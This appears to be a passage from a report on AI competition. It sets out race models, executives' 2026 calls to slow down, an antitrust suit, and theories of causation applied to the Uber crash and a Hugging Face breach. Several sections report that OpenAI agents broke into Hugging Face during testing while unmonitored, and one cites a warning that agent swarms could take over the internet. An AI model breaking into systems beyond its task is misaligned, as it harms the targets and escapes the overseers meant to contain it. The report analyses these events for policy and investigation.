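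Researchers could look for a natural experiment within AI. When a company unexpectedly releases a strong coding model, for example, developers of rival coding models come under pressure at once, while those working on music or medical images mostly do not. Researchers could record how long each group's next release spent in testing, then run the same safety tests on models released before and after the surprise. That would avoid relying on news reports of harm. Unaffected developers would be hard to find, however, because the largest companies compete in almost every kind of AI and several of them may release something in the same month.

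## Mathematical models of AI races

Researchers use mathematical models of AI races to study how competition could lead developers to cut precautions, but a small change in a model's assumptions can reverse its result.

### Two teams who know each other's strength

Much of the later work builds on or cites Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, who imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. They describe the race with a few quantities:

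- **Capability (c)** is how good a team is at building AI.
- **Safety level (s)** runs from 0, for no precautions, to 1, for complete safety. It is also the probability that the team's AI works without a disaster.
- **The lead (Δ)** is the difference in capability between the best team and the second best.
- **Enmity (e)** is how much a team minds losing, from 0 to 1. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster.

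Each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Precautions therefore slow a team down.

Suppose there are two teams, and each knows the other's capability. If the leader chooses a safety level s, the rival can overtake it only by setting its own safety just below s − Δ. The rival would then win, and its expected payoff would be about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win instead, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). Overtaking pays when

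s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the rival's choices look like this:

| Leader's safety level | Rival's payoff if it overtakes | Rival's payoff if it lets the leader win |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.15 |

A leader that takes every precaution loses to a rival that takes slightly fewer. The leader can win again by cutting its own safety, and the rival can respond by cutting further. This continues until the leader's safety level reaches 0.4, where the rival no longer gains by overtaking. Armstrong and colleagues give the leader's safety level as Δ/e, the lead divided by the enmity. The chance of disaster is then 1 − 0.4, or 0.6. If enmity falls to 0.25, the leader's safety level rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 0.2. Once the lead is at least as large as the enmity,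 the leader can take every precaution and still win.

The formula also implies that if the two teams are exactly level and mind losing at all, the leader's safety level is zero and disaster is certain. Both teams then get nothing, although with enmity of 0.5 either could have had a payoff of 0.5 by letting a fully careful rival win. Real managers who foresaw this would probably try to avoid it, for example through a merger or an agreement, which the basic model does not allow.

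### What the teams know and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues then let chance set each team's capability, anywhere between 0 and a maximum they call μ. When μ is large, skill matters more to the outcome than skipping precautions does. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Situation | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
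|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know nothing about their capabilities, because they cannot tell whether it is close. A leader that sees a rival just behind it cuts precautions to stay in front. But the last row shows that when enmity and μ are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

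Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and the winner of a five-team race is rarely weak. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1%.

The finding about information depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) replaces that rule with one under which a small lead improves a state's chance of winning but does not guarantee it. In this model, states that learn they are far apart relax, while states that learn they are close cut safety sharply. Public information is less risky than private information, except in races where a small lead nearly decides the result. Whether AI developers should tell one another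 about their progress therefore depends on how much a narrow lead improves the chance of winning, which cannot be determined from either model.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out another assumption in the original model, that a disaster affects all the firms equally. The incidents described in news reports and lawsuits rarely do. When a chatbot gives a user a dangerous answer, its developer may owe damages or lose customers, while its competitors are unharmed and may even benefit. The prospect of bearing such losses alone gives a developer a reason to be careful, which the model leaves out.

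### How safer technology can increase the danger

It seems obvious that a new safety technique should make a race safer, but it can also make haste more attractive. Take two made-up developers who compete for a prize worth 1. If they work at the same speed, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one hurries, it wins 60% of the time. A careful developer's AI causes a disaster 10% of the time and a hurried one's 30% of the time. A new technique halves both figures. Each developer's expected payoff is its chance of winning multiplied by the chance that its AI works:

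| | Payoff from care | Payoff from haste |
|---|---|---|
| Before the technique, against a careful rival | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Before the technique, against a hurried rival | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| After the technique, against a careful rival | 0.475 | 0.51 |
| After the technique, against a hurried rival | 0.38 | 0.425 |

Before the technique, each developer does better by being careful, whatever its rival does, so both are careful and the risk is 10%. Once the technique is available, each does better by hurrying, so both hurry and the risk rises to 15%. The key assumption is that developers can turn extra safety into extra speed. A technique that cut the risk of hurrying from 30% to 5%, however, would leave everyone safer even if both developers then hurried.

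A competitor that is behind may also choose to wait. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can deploy a technology before they have learned to reduce its risks. In the model, the lagging state waits until it has caught up before using the risky technology if the two sides are only moderately hostile or if the lagging state is not very capable. By contrast, participants in the laboratory race described earlier took more risks when they fell behind.

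*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* also presents an evolutionary model. It assumes that strategies that earn more become more common as others copy them, so players need not work out the best strategy. A few conditional strategies were enough to reproduce the participants' behaviour, with a player's choice depending partly on what the opponent had done in the previous round. If developers behave the same way, one company's shortcut could spread through the industry without anyone planning a race, and one company's restraint might spread too. But the copying assumption works best for large populations, and only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI. These companies also have strategists who try to work out what their rivals will do next.

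### Whether greater danger stops the race

Models from 2025 and 2026 reach different conclusions about whether developers race when a disaster would ruin everybody. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that they race however large the catastrophe would be. A simplified version of the reasoning uses a prize V and a disaster that causes a loss of D and occurs with probability p, whoever deploys the AI. A developer that deploys first expects V − pD, while one that waits as its rival deploys expects −pD. Deploying first is therefore better by V, whatever the size of D. This result assumes that the rival would deploy an equally dangerous system if the developer waited. If waiting made the rival more careful, D would no longer cancel out.

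In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion because they let two firms watch and respond to each other. Each firm can keep advancing its technology or stop for good. Advancing raises its profits and takes some from its rival, but it also adds to the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If another month of development would raise a firm's future profits by 4% and add a 1% risk of disaster, the firm would continue whatever its rival did. If the gain later fell to 2% and the added risk rose to 3%, the firm would prefer to stop if its rival stopped too.

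If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither continues past the point where the risk exceeds the gain, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival, now alone, would lose by going on. If detection is slow, a firm that stops may give up profits for a long time before its rival responds, so both may race until a disaster occurs. The same can happen if each doubts that the other is rational enough to stop. Better monitoring does not always help at first, because when trust is moderate it can encourage each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

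Information makes the race safer in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whereas it usually makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Armstrong and colleagues' teams learn how strong their rivals are before making their one choice about safety, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms see what their rivals are doing and can still change course. A scoreboard showing how capable AI developers' unreleased models are could therefore make a race more dangerous, while inspections that confirm a pause could make it safer.

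### Putting numbers on the race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much of the speed of AI development comes from competition. Gan models three laboratories during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering behind AI and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. In the main scenario, racing laboratories complete the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the same pace for all three, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance of catastrophe.

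Gan identifies two causes of the gap in risk. The three laboratories compete for a commercial prize that favours whoever arrives earlier, and each counts only a third of the danger its speed adds, because the others bear the rest. Removing the competition first closes more than 90% of the gap. Its share depends on which cause is removed first, because a laboratory that ignores two-thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight to every reward for speed, including the prize. Averaged over both orders, the competition explains 65% of the gap.

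Gan partly built this result into the model. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and not from measurements. Gan assumed that racing laboratories put half their computing power into capability research, and then chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so. At that speed, a month's delay by every laboratory would lower Gan's measure of accumulated danger by 0.083 and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. Each laboratory in the model counts a third of the danger and is impatient enough to refuse a delay that saves it less than 0.0025, so impatience can explain giving up a total saving of only 0.0075. Gan attributes the rest to the contest, but overconfidence or a dislike of delay could also explain it. If the takeoff period lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of contest fits the assumed behaviour.

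The model is more useful for comparing policies under the same assumptions. If every laboratory had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would still be 53.6%. One laboratory slowing down alone would achieve much less than a rule for all three, because its rivals would slow only partially. If every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, all three would slow to the coordinated pace, since none could get ahead. Gan notes that real open-source releases are far from this ideal because they are late and incomplete.

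### When competition rewards safety

Most of these models assume from the start that safety conflicts with winning. Armstrong and colleagues use a formula in which precautions lower a team's score, so they assume that customers, courts and governments will not reward caution. Gan leaves customers out of the laboratories' final payoff to isolate the incentive to develop faster.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes the incentives developers have to take precautions. Customers may avoid a company with a reputation for unsafe products. People harmed by an AI system can sue its developer. Regulators can fine companies or keep their products off the market. If these pressures are strong enough, a developer that cuts precautions loses money and business goes to more careful competitors, so competition can favour safety. Patients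 in the English hospital study and the hospital buyers in the invented chatbot case can exert some pressure of this kind.

Liability would change the outcome of the made-up race. Suppose that after the new technique arrives, a developer whose AI causes a disaster must also pay damages equal to the prize. The damages double the developer's loss from a disaster, which offsets the halved probability. Taking care is then more profitable than hurrying again, with an expected payoff of 0.45 against 0.42 if the rival is careful and 0.36 against 0.35 if the rival hurries. Both developers therefore take care, and with the new technique the risk of disaster is only 5%.

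Liability works only if somebody can trace the harm to the developer and the developer can afford to pay. It therefore works better for a faulty medical chatbot than for a disaster that would bankrupt the developer or leave no working courts. Reputational pressure also depends on customers noticing the fault and disliking it. Askell and colleagues argue that, despite these incentives, competition can still lead companies to invest too little in safety, and that developers may need to cooperate to avoid this.

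Some people doubt that AI development is a race in the sense these models assume. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) quotes a sceptic who does not expect people to end up "literally racing ahead with no thought to safety". It also reports the objection that there may never be a winner, because systems will keep improving. This second objection weakens models with a single winner more than it weakens Fudenberg and Koh's, in which firms earn profits continuously. The sceptic could be right about developers' attitudes and competition could still cause harm, because a company that is very concerned about safety can still drop a test to meet a deadline.

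### The slowdown statements of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for developers to improve AI models more slowly. Berkowitz's *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026) reports that Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents like the one behind the Hugging Face breach might be able to take over the entire internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier", and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

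The September statements fit the stage in Fudenberg and Koh's model at which each firm would prefer to stop if its rival did. Their paper opens with an earlier example from the World Economic Forum in January, where Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Those remarks helped to motivate the model, so they are not an independent test of it. The September statements are slightly better evidence because they came after the paper.

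These are only statements, and the executives could have had other motives for making them. An Anthropic researcher had resigned that week with a public warning, and Berkowitz describes a surge of anger among the public and in Congress. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Musk had a commercial interest in Anthropic when he gave his endorsement, as it is a major customer for his data centres. The executives were also talking mainly about future systems. They could be right that competition now makes it hard to slow down, even if they have never released a product too early.

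Some of the companies' actions fit the simplest race models poorly. OpenAI had already slowed work on its Astra model in August, and Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for others to do the same. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the plan would give the evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops. Both steps show that competition left the companies some freedom to take care. Each was a smaller sacrifice than a long halt, so neither shows that a company would give up its position in the race.

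ABC News also lists obstacles to a joint slowdown besides rivalry between the companies. President Donald Trump opposed a slowdown, the White House did not want to fall behind China, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had been preparing to sell shares to the public, though OpenAI said it would not do so in 2026.

The day before the essay, Altman had told Fortune that he expected the leading companies to work out a joint plan. Oreskovic (2026) notes in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* that it was unclear whether a pause would mean stopping some work or only slowing it, and how anyone would monitor the companies. Those details matter in the models because firms can rely on each other's restraint only if they can see it.

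On 29 September six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because it does not limit how much computing power each laboratory uses for capability research. The audits could still reduce risk by improving safety work.

### The antitrust suit

On 18 September four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they claim that the companies broke section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to Fortune, they argue that slower progress reduces the value of subscriptions. The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law.

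*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies on press reports and the executives' own public statements, not on leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The complaint describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman then said that OpenAI did not need to wait for one, and the next day his policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, but they treat this sequence as proof that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

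The suit shows that the legal risk of coordinating is real, which helps explain why companies that all say they want to slow down might not. It does not show that they made an agreement or that one would be illegal. The plaintiffs also assume that competition would have produced faster progress. The executives also say that competition speeds up progress, though for the opposite reason, and neither side has measured by how much.

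The companies have found little official support for an antitrust exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and permission to agree on limits. The Trump administration called their request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Most of the antitrust specialists in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also resisted an exemption, though they thought guidance from the agencies would help. One warned that some industries had used safety as an excuse for standards that harmed competition.

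A developer can still slow down without an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this can be enough if its rivals see it stop and respond. In Gan's model, slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule, partly because each laboratory chooses its pace once and keeps to it. The value of acting alone therefore depends on how real competitors would respond, and the September statements are too general to show this.

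A race model can show how pressure could lead a developer to drop a precaution and so cause harm, but not that this happened in a particular case. To apply the formula Δ/e to the Hugging Face breach, an investigator would need to know how large OpenAI believed its lead was, how much its executives minded losing it, and which monitoring they gave up as a result. With that information, the investigator could trace the decision directly, and the formula would add little.

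## Arguments over whether distant pressure is a cause

Investigators could prove that a manager dropped a test to meet a launch date, and that the test would have caught the fault, and still disagree about whether the launch date was a cause of the harm. Any harm depends on many conditions, and people call only a few of them causes. Philosophers, epidemiologists and safety researchers have proposed several ways to choose which conditions count as causes, and these methods give different answers for the Uber crash in Tempe and the Hugging Face breach of July 2026.

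### Mill and Mackie on sets of conditions

The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill thought people had no philosophical right to single out one condition as the cause. "The real cause, is the whole of these antecedents," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Hitchcock and Knobe's *Cause and Norm* (2009). The twentieth-century philosopher David Lewis dismissed the usual ways of choosing one condition as "principles of invidious discrimination". Bebb and Beebee's *Causal selection and egalitarianism* gives the example of an email. The sender caused it to go by pressing "send", but on this view the electricity reaching the laptop was equally a cause.

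If the Tempe crash depended on a deadline at Uber, Mill would count the deadline as a cause alongside the operator's phone use, but he would also have to count the invention of the car. On his view, investigators can cite pressure as a cause, but they have no reason to cite it ahead of thousands of other conditions.

The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie gave the idea more structure in the 1960s. He argued that a cause is typically a necessary part of a set of conditions that is sufficient for the effect, though other sets could also have produced it. A short circuit, for example, burns down a house only if there is something flammable nearby and no working sprinkler. These conditions are enough together, but the others would not be enough without the short circuit. The house could also have burned down in a different way. Epidemiologists use a similar account. Rothman and Greenland (2005)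 explain in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* that smoking causes lung cancer only in combination with other factors, such as genetic susceptibility.

For the Tempe crash, a sufficient set of conditions might include the software's confusion about what it had detected, the disabled Volvo brakes, an operator looking at her phone and an empty seat beside her. These would be enough to produce the crash whatever the reason for the empty seat. A deadline can belong only to an earlier set, the one that led Uber to remove the second operator. That set might have consisted of a deadline, a wish for more test miles and the new tablet. In the explanation offered by the NTSB's vice chairman, complacency takes the place of the deadline. Mackie's account can't settle which explanation is right, but it shows that investigators need to find out which set of conditions led Uber to remove the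 operator.

### Abnormal conditions and free choices

Hart and Honoré rejected Mill's view that every necessary factor is "equally entitled" to be called the cause, according to a book review published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science. They thought that people look in particular for abnormal conditions and for free, deliberate and informed human acts. Oxygen is a mere condition of a house fire, but it would be a cause of a fire in a factory that was supposed to keep oxygen out. When someone intentionally causes harm, people do not usually trace the causes back through that person to earlier events.

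The Uber operator broke a rule by watching her phone, so her conduct was abnormal. She chose to watch it but did not mean anyone to get hurt, so her choice does not stop Uber's earlier decisions from counting as causes.

Tracing the causes back from Uber's managers to their competitors is harder, because the managers had time to think and nobody at Waymo made them remove the second operator. Hart and Honoré recognised that one person can contribute to a harm by giving another a reason to act, for example through an order or a threat. An executive who tells staff to hurry fits this description, but a rival that merely announces its launch date does not fit it well, because it is not trying to make anyone else act. On their approach, pressure inside a company can therefore count as a cause more easily than competition can.

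The Hugging Face breach is a complicated case because AI agents carried it out. Hart and Honoré were writing about people, and it is unclear whether an AI agent can act freely in their sense. If it can, the agents' decision to break in might seem to prevent OpenAI's earlier decisions from counting as causes. But Hart and Honoré made an exception for someone who had a duty to guard against the act that occurred, such as a decorator who leaves a client's house unlocked, after which a thief gets in. OpenAI was responsible for containing its agents, so its lack of monitors could still be a cause either way.

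### Broken norms

Hitchcock and Knobe describe experiments on how people choose between causes. In each story below, two things were both necessary for the outcome, but only one broke a norm. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that each had caused the outcome.

| Story | Rating of what broke the norm | Rating of what did not |
|---|---|---|
| A professor, against the rules, and an assistant take the last pens, and a receptionist cannot write down a message | 5.2 (professor) | 2.8 (assistant) |
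| A doctor, against hospital policy, and a pharmacist approve a drug, and the patient recovers | 3.9 (doctor) | 2.5 (pharmacist) |
| A red wire, which should be elsewhere, and a black wire touch a battery, and a machine short-circuits | 4.9 (red wire) | 2.7 (black wire) |

The second and third stories come from a study of 3,422 people, 327 of whom were philosophy professors or had doctorates in philosophy. The pattern does not arise only because people confuse causation with blame, since it also appears when the outcome is a patient's recovery, for which nobody deserves blame, and when the cause is a wire, which cannot be blamed. Hitchcock and Knobe argue that the habit is useful. They say the best way to prevent a repetition is usually to correct whatever was abnormal, because changing something normal to compensate may create new problems.

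What stands out as a cause of the Tempe crash depends on which norm people apply. By Uber's own rules, the operator's conduct stands out, because she broke the rule about phones, while driving with one operator had become the company's standard practice. By the standard of what a careful developer ought to do, Uber's decision to have her work alone stands out too.

Hitchcock and Knobe think people blend what usually happens and what ought to happen into one sense of what is normal. If so, haste will look less like a cause as it becomes more common, even if it remains just as dangerous. People who work in a hurried industry may be especially poor judges of whether haste contributed to an accident.

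Norms matter even more for omissions. Woodward's *What Explains Causal Selection?* discusses a gardener who fails to water some plants, which then die. The Queen did not water them either, but watering them was not her job. Likewise, nobody outside OpenAI monitored the agents that attacked Hugging Face. People single out OpenAI's failure because it was responsible for monitoring them and was already monitoring most of its internal coding agents.

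### What would happen if the condition changed

James Woodward counts a condition as a cause if an intervention that changed it, while leaving everything else alone, would change the outcome. He also considers some causes more informative than others, depending on how stable and specific their relationship to the effect is. A *stable* relationship continues to hold when the surrounding circumstances change. A *specific* relationship is one in which particular changes to the cause produce particular changes to the effect, as when turning a volume knob changes the loudness.

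The Volvo brakes do well on both counts. In Volvo's simulation they usually prevented the collision, even with variations in how Herzberg walked. A launch date does much worse. If Uber had postponed its driverless service by six months, managers might have put the second operator back or used the time to drive more miles with one, depending on what else they believed and wanted. The same contrast applies to the breach. OpenAI could rerun its monitors on saved records, but it could not test what would have happened that summer with a later release date.

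However, a cause can be important without having one specific effect. Woodward gives the example of a weakened immune system, which may not kill anyone by itself but can kill in combination with any of many infections. He calls such a cause robust. Doctors who recorded only the infections would miss what the deaths had in common. Pressure may work in the same way, by weakening several precautions so that some fault eventually gets past them. The press reports about Uber slightly support this, because they connect haste both to the single operator and to software that ignored some of what the car detected. Investigators would need to find the same pattern in many more organisations to show that pressure generally works like this.

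Woodward also reports that when either of two causes would have been enough to produce an effect, people tend to pick the more common one as the cause. They may be reasoning like a doctor who cannot tell which of two diseases produced a symptom and bets on the more common. A commentator who blames "the race" for a hurried release may be making a similar bet. The bet may be sensible, but it is based on what usually makes companies hurry and adds no evidence about that particular release.

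### If every developer is under pressure

All the leading AI developers have rivals, investors and release dates. Since this pressure is present whether a release goes well or badly, it does not seem to explain the difference. Explaining why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during this test, and not during others, requires finding something unusual about it, such as the large number of impossible questions.

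Mackie's work helps explain why this objection is powerful. He thought that people look for causes within a *causal field*, the range of cases they are comparing, and that a feature shared by the whole field cannot distinguish one case from another. Experiments suggest that people reason this way. In a 1991 study by Cheng and Novick, which Woodward cites, participants did not consider a factor a cause if it was always present.

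A formula proposed by Thomas Icard and colleagues, which Woodward examines, predicts how strongly people will select a condition. Suppose a harm needs two conditions, C and A, neither of which affects the other. If P(C) and P(A) are how often each occurs, the score for C is

1 − P(C) + P(C) × P(A).

Imagine that schedule pressure is present in 95% of test programmes and unsolvable questions in 10%, and that a breach requires both. The scores are

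- schedule pressure: 1 − 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.145
- unsolvable questions: 1 − 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.995

People would overwhelmingly select the questions, although removing either condition would have prevented the breach. If pressure were present in every programme, its score would fall to 0.10. The formula describes people's judgements, not how much each condition contributed. It also cannot directly compare a deadline with a safeguard that the deadline removed, because one condition affects the other.

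A partial reply to the objection is that pressure varies. It rises when a rival announces a product and falls when a company has a comfortable lead. *The role of philosophy of science in Responsible Research and Innovation (RRI)* makes a related point about obesity. People call diet the root cause of the increase because diets have changed recently and genes have not. If diets had stayed the same for generations, people would look to genes to explain why some were heavier than others. Similarly, a rise in pressure could help explain why a company dropped a precaution this year that it had taken last year. But this reply does not help where pressure has stayed much the same.

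### Geoffrey Rose's reply, and how far it reaches

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose (not the Rose who studied airline profits) gave a more general answer in 1985, arguing that the causes of individual cases of a disease may differ from the causes of its rate in a population. Marmot, in *Economic and social determinants of disease*, illustrates this with a population in which everyone has smoked the same amount. Smoking could not explain why one person there got lung cancer and another did not. A researcher who studied only that population would find differences in susceptibility and might never suspect cigarettes. Comparing it with a population that smoked less could reveal the effect of smoking.

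The earlier made-up example, in which a close rival raised the rate of serious faults from 14% to 18% of launches, shows how the same thing could happen in AI. Suppose every company has a close rival. A researcher who compares faulty launches with sound ones will find that about two-thirds of the faulty ones had dropped a test, against about a third of the sound ones, and will rightly conclude that dropping tests is dangerous. The comparison will not reveal the effect of rivalry, because every company has a rival, but rivalry is still responsible for four of every 18 faults.

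Marmot's figures from a study of British civil servants show how different the two questions can be. Age, smoking and employment level together explained only 7% of the individual variation in deaths from lung cancer, because most smokers do not die of it. Yet 95% of the lung cancer deaths were among smokers.

The two kinds of cause also suggest different remedies. If children in a village fall ill from dirty water, a study of individual families may show that boiling it helps, while a comparison with other villages may show that the village needs a clean supply. Better monitoring at one AI company is like boiling the water, while rules that made every developer test for longer would be closer to providing a clean supply.

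Rose's argument shows that pressure could raise the rate of harm even if bad releases are made under no more pressure than good ones. Showing that it does so requires a comparison with a population under less pressure, and there is only one frontier AI industry. Researchers could compare it with other industries or with its own past, but much else differs between them. Marmot notes that comparing populations also risks the *ecological fallacy*. A population with more smokers may have more cancer without the smokers being the ones who get it. Similarly, an industry could become more competitive and have more accidents while the accidents occurred mainly at companies under no pressure. The Chilean study of vehicle inspections reduced this problem by following the same inspection companies before and after a competitor arrived, which nobody has yet done for AI developers.

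Rose's distinction also does not settle what caused a particular case. If everyone in a population smoked, smoking would still cause many of the individual cancers, though it could not explain why some smokers fell ill and others did not. Similarly, pressure could be a cause of the Hugging Face breach even though every developer is under it. To show that it was, an investigator would still need evidence from inside OpenAI, such as the emails about monitoring.

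### How far back investigators should look

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied accidents in hazardous industries, pointed out that investigators can always trace the causes of an accident further back, so they need a reason to stop. He identified three common *stopping rules*. Investigators stop when they run out of information, when they reach something abnormal that seems familiar enough to serve as an explanation, or when they find a cause they know how to fix. None of these rules marks a natural boundary between causes and background conditions.

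The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face breach stopped for lack of information, since it had records of what the agents did but not of what managers decided. The NTSB traced the Tempe crash as far as Uber's safety culture. It probably stopped there partly because of the other two rules, since a poor safety culture is a familiar explanation for accidents and Uber could improve its own. If the board had been writing for lawmakers who could change how companies compete, it might reasonably have traced the causes further back.

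James Reason's Swiss cheese model did much to draw attention to managers' decisions, but he came to worry that investigators were going too far back. According to *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), he wrote in 1997 that "the pendulum may have swung too far" towards contributions widely separated in time and place from the accident. He later added that remote conditions affect many organisations, whether or not they have accidents, and are mostly beyond the control of the managers who read the report. Other researchers warned in 2004 that investigations based on his model could become a "witch-hunt for the latent offenders" even when front-line error had been the main factor.

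Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, takes the opposite view. She treats safety as a problem of control. Lawmakers set limits for regulators, regulators for companies, managers for staff and staff for machines, while information about how well the limits are working should flow back up. An accident means this control failed somewhere, so an investigation that leaves out the upper levels is incomplete. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, also considers causes that form loops, which a one-way chain from a deadline to a crash would leave out. Uber may have had such a loop, in which managers grew more confident after a run of trips without a serious crash, removed a precaution as a result, and then seemed to be proved right by further uneventful trips.

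Leveson calls the Swiss cheese model an updated version of the 1930s Domino model, partly because she thinks it always ends with an operator's unsafe act. Larouzee and Le Coze reply that critics look only at the popular diagram. A 1993 version had a separate path from managers' decisions straight to weakened defences, which Reason added after studying accidents such as Challenger. The Hugging Face breach fits that path fairly well, because the monitors were missing before anyone on duty could have misjudged an alert.

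Reason's warning and Leveson's argument conflict less than they seem to, because they are meant for different readers. The head of safety at one AI company cannot end competition between developers, and a report that dwells on it may distract from faults the company could fix, whereas a regulator or legislature can change the incentives for every developer. Reason's point about evidence applies to both readers, however. The further back an investigator goes, the more likely organisations without accidents are to have had the same condition, and the more the investigator needs to compare them with the organisation that had the accident. Reason also accepted that no crucial experiment could refute his model, so placing a deadline on a diagram of the model does not prove that the deadline mattered.

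### The words "proximal" and "distal"

Epidemiologists use "proximal" and "distal" much as accident investigators use "proximate" and "distal". For example, they call low income a distal cause of ill health. The epidemiologist Nancy Krieger thinks this is the wrong way to picture the causes of disease, as Frakt explains in *The Proximal/Distal Paradigm*. In one of her examples, a smoker inhales a product that the tobacco industry designed and sold, so the industry is less remote from the smoker's illness than it may seem.

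*Framing action to reduce health inequalities* reports Krieger's concern that calling causes "distal" artificially separates social causes from biological ones and obscures how they interact. Other critics say the term suggests that causes act in only one direction, which leaves out feedback and people's own choices.

Her criticism applies to the Hugging Face breach, where the word "distal" can make the pressure of a release date sound weak or vague when it was neither. Two employees reportedly asked for better monitoring and were told about the release date in response. If their account is right, the pressure was present in the same conversation in which executives declined to slow the tests.

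The word "distal" is still a useful reminder of how much somebody has to prove, since every intermediate step needs its own evidence. But the number of steps does not show how much a condition matters. It also depends on how finely an investigator divides the chain, since describing one step in more detail can turn it into three.

Extra detail about how a pressure led to a harm can have opposite effects on different readers. *On the Interpretation and Use of Mediation* observes that lawyers tend to regard a remote cause as a weaker cause, or not a cause at all, whereas psychologists find a causal claim more convincing when they can see the process in between. An investigator who traces the effects of a deadline through six meetings may persuade a scientist that the deadline contributed to a harm, while helping a defence lawyer argue that it was too remote.

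### Causes and excuses

Disputes about causes are often also disputes about blame. Executives may say competition left them no choice if an investigator names it as a cause, but leaving it out may put most of the blame on whoever was closest to the harm, as happened to the operator in Tempe.

Blaming that person can also leave the danger in place. The Institute of Medicine's *To Err is Human* (2000), a report on medical errors in the United States, argues that blaming an individual does not change the other factors that contributed to an error, so the same error is likely to happen again. Uber had already caught other operators breaking its phone rules, so replacing one operator would not have solved the problem.

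People's moral views can affect what they regard as a cause. Hitchcock and Knobe cite an experiment in which supporters and opponents of abortion rights made different causal judgements about the same acts. Whether people distrust or admire AI companies may likewise affect how readily they attribute an accident to greed or to an unforeseeable fault. Investigators can limit this effect by asking what would have happened without the pressure before they ask who behaved badly.

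Whether pressure was a cause and whether it was an excuse are separate questions. A manager who drops a test because a rival is about to launch is responding to real pressure, but is also making a choice. The pressure is a good excuse only if the manager had no reasonable alternative. Evidence of an alternative may come from a colleague who proposed a delay, another company that accepted one, or the same company's behaviour at another time. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026, weeks after the breach, when it still had the same competitors. The later delay does not make the release date any less likely to have been a cause in July, but it makes it harder for OpenAI's executives to argue that they could not have waited.

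## How incident records could code organisational and competitive factors

Editors of an incident database have to record something even when the evidence is incomplete and people disagree about what counts as a cause. Aviation investigators have dealt with this problem for decades, and their methods differ in how far back they trace an accident and how they record what they find.

### Where accident investigators put the organisation

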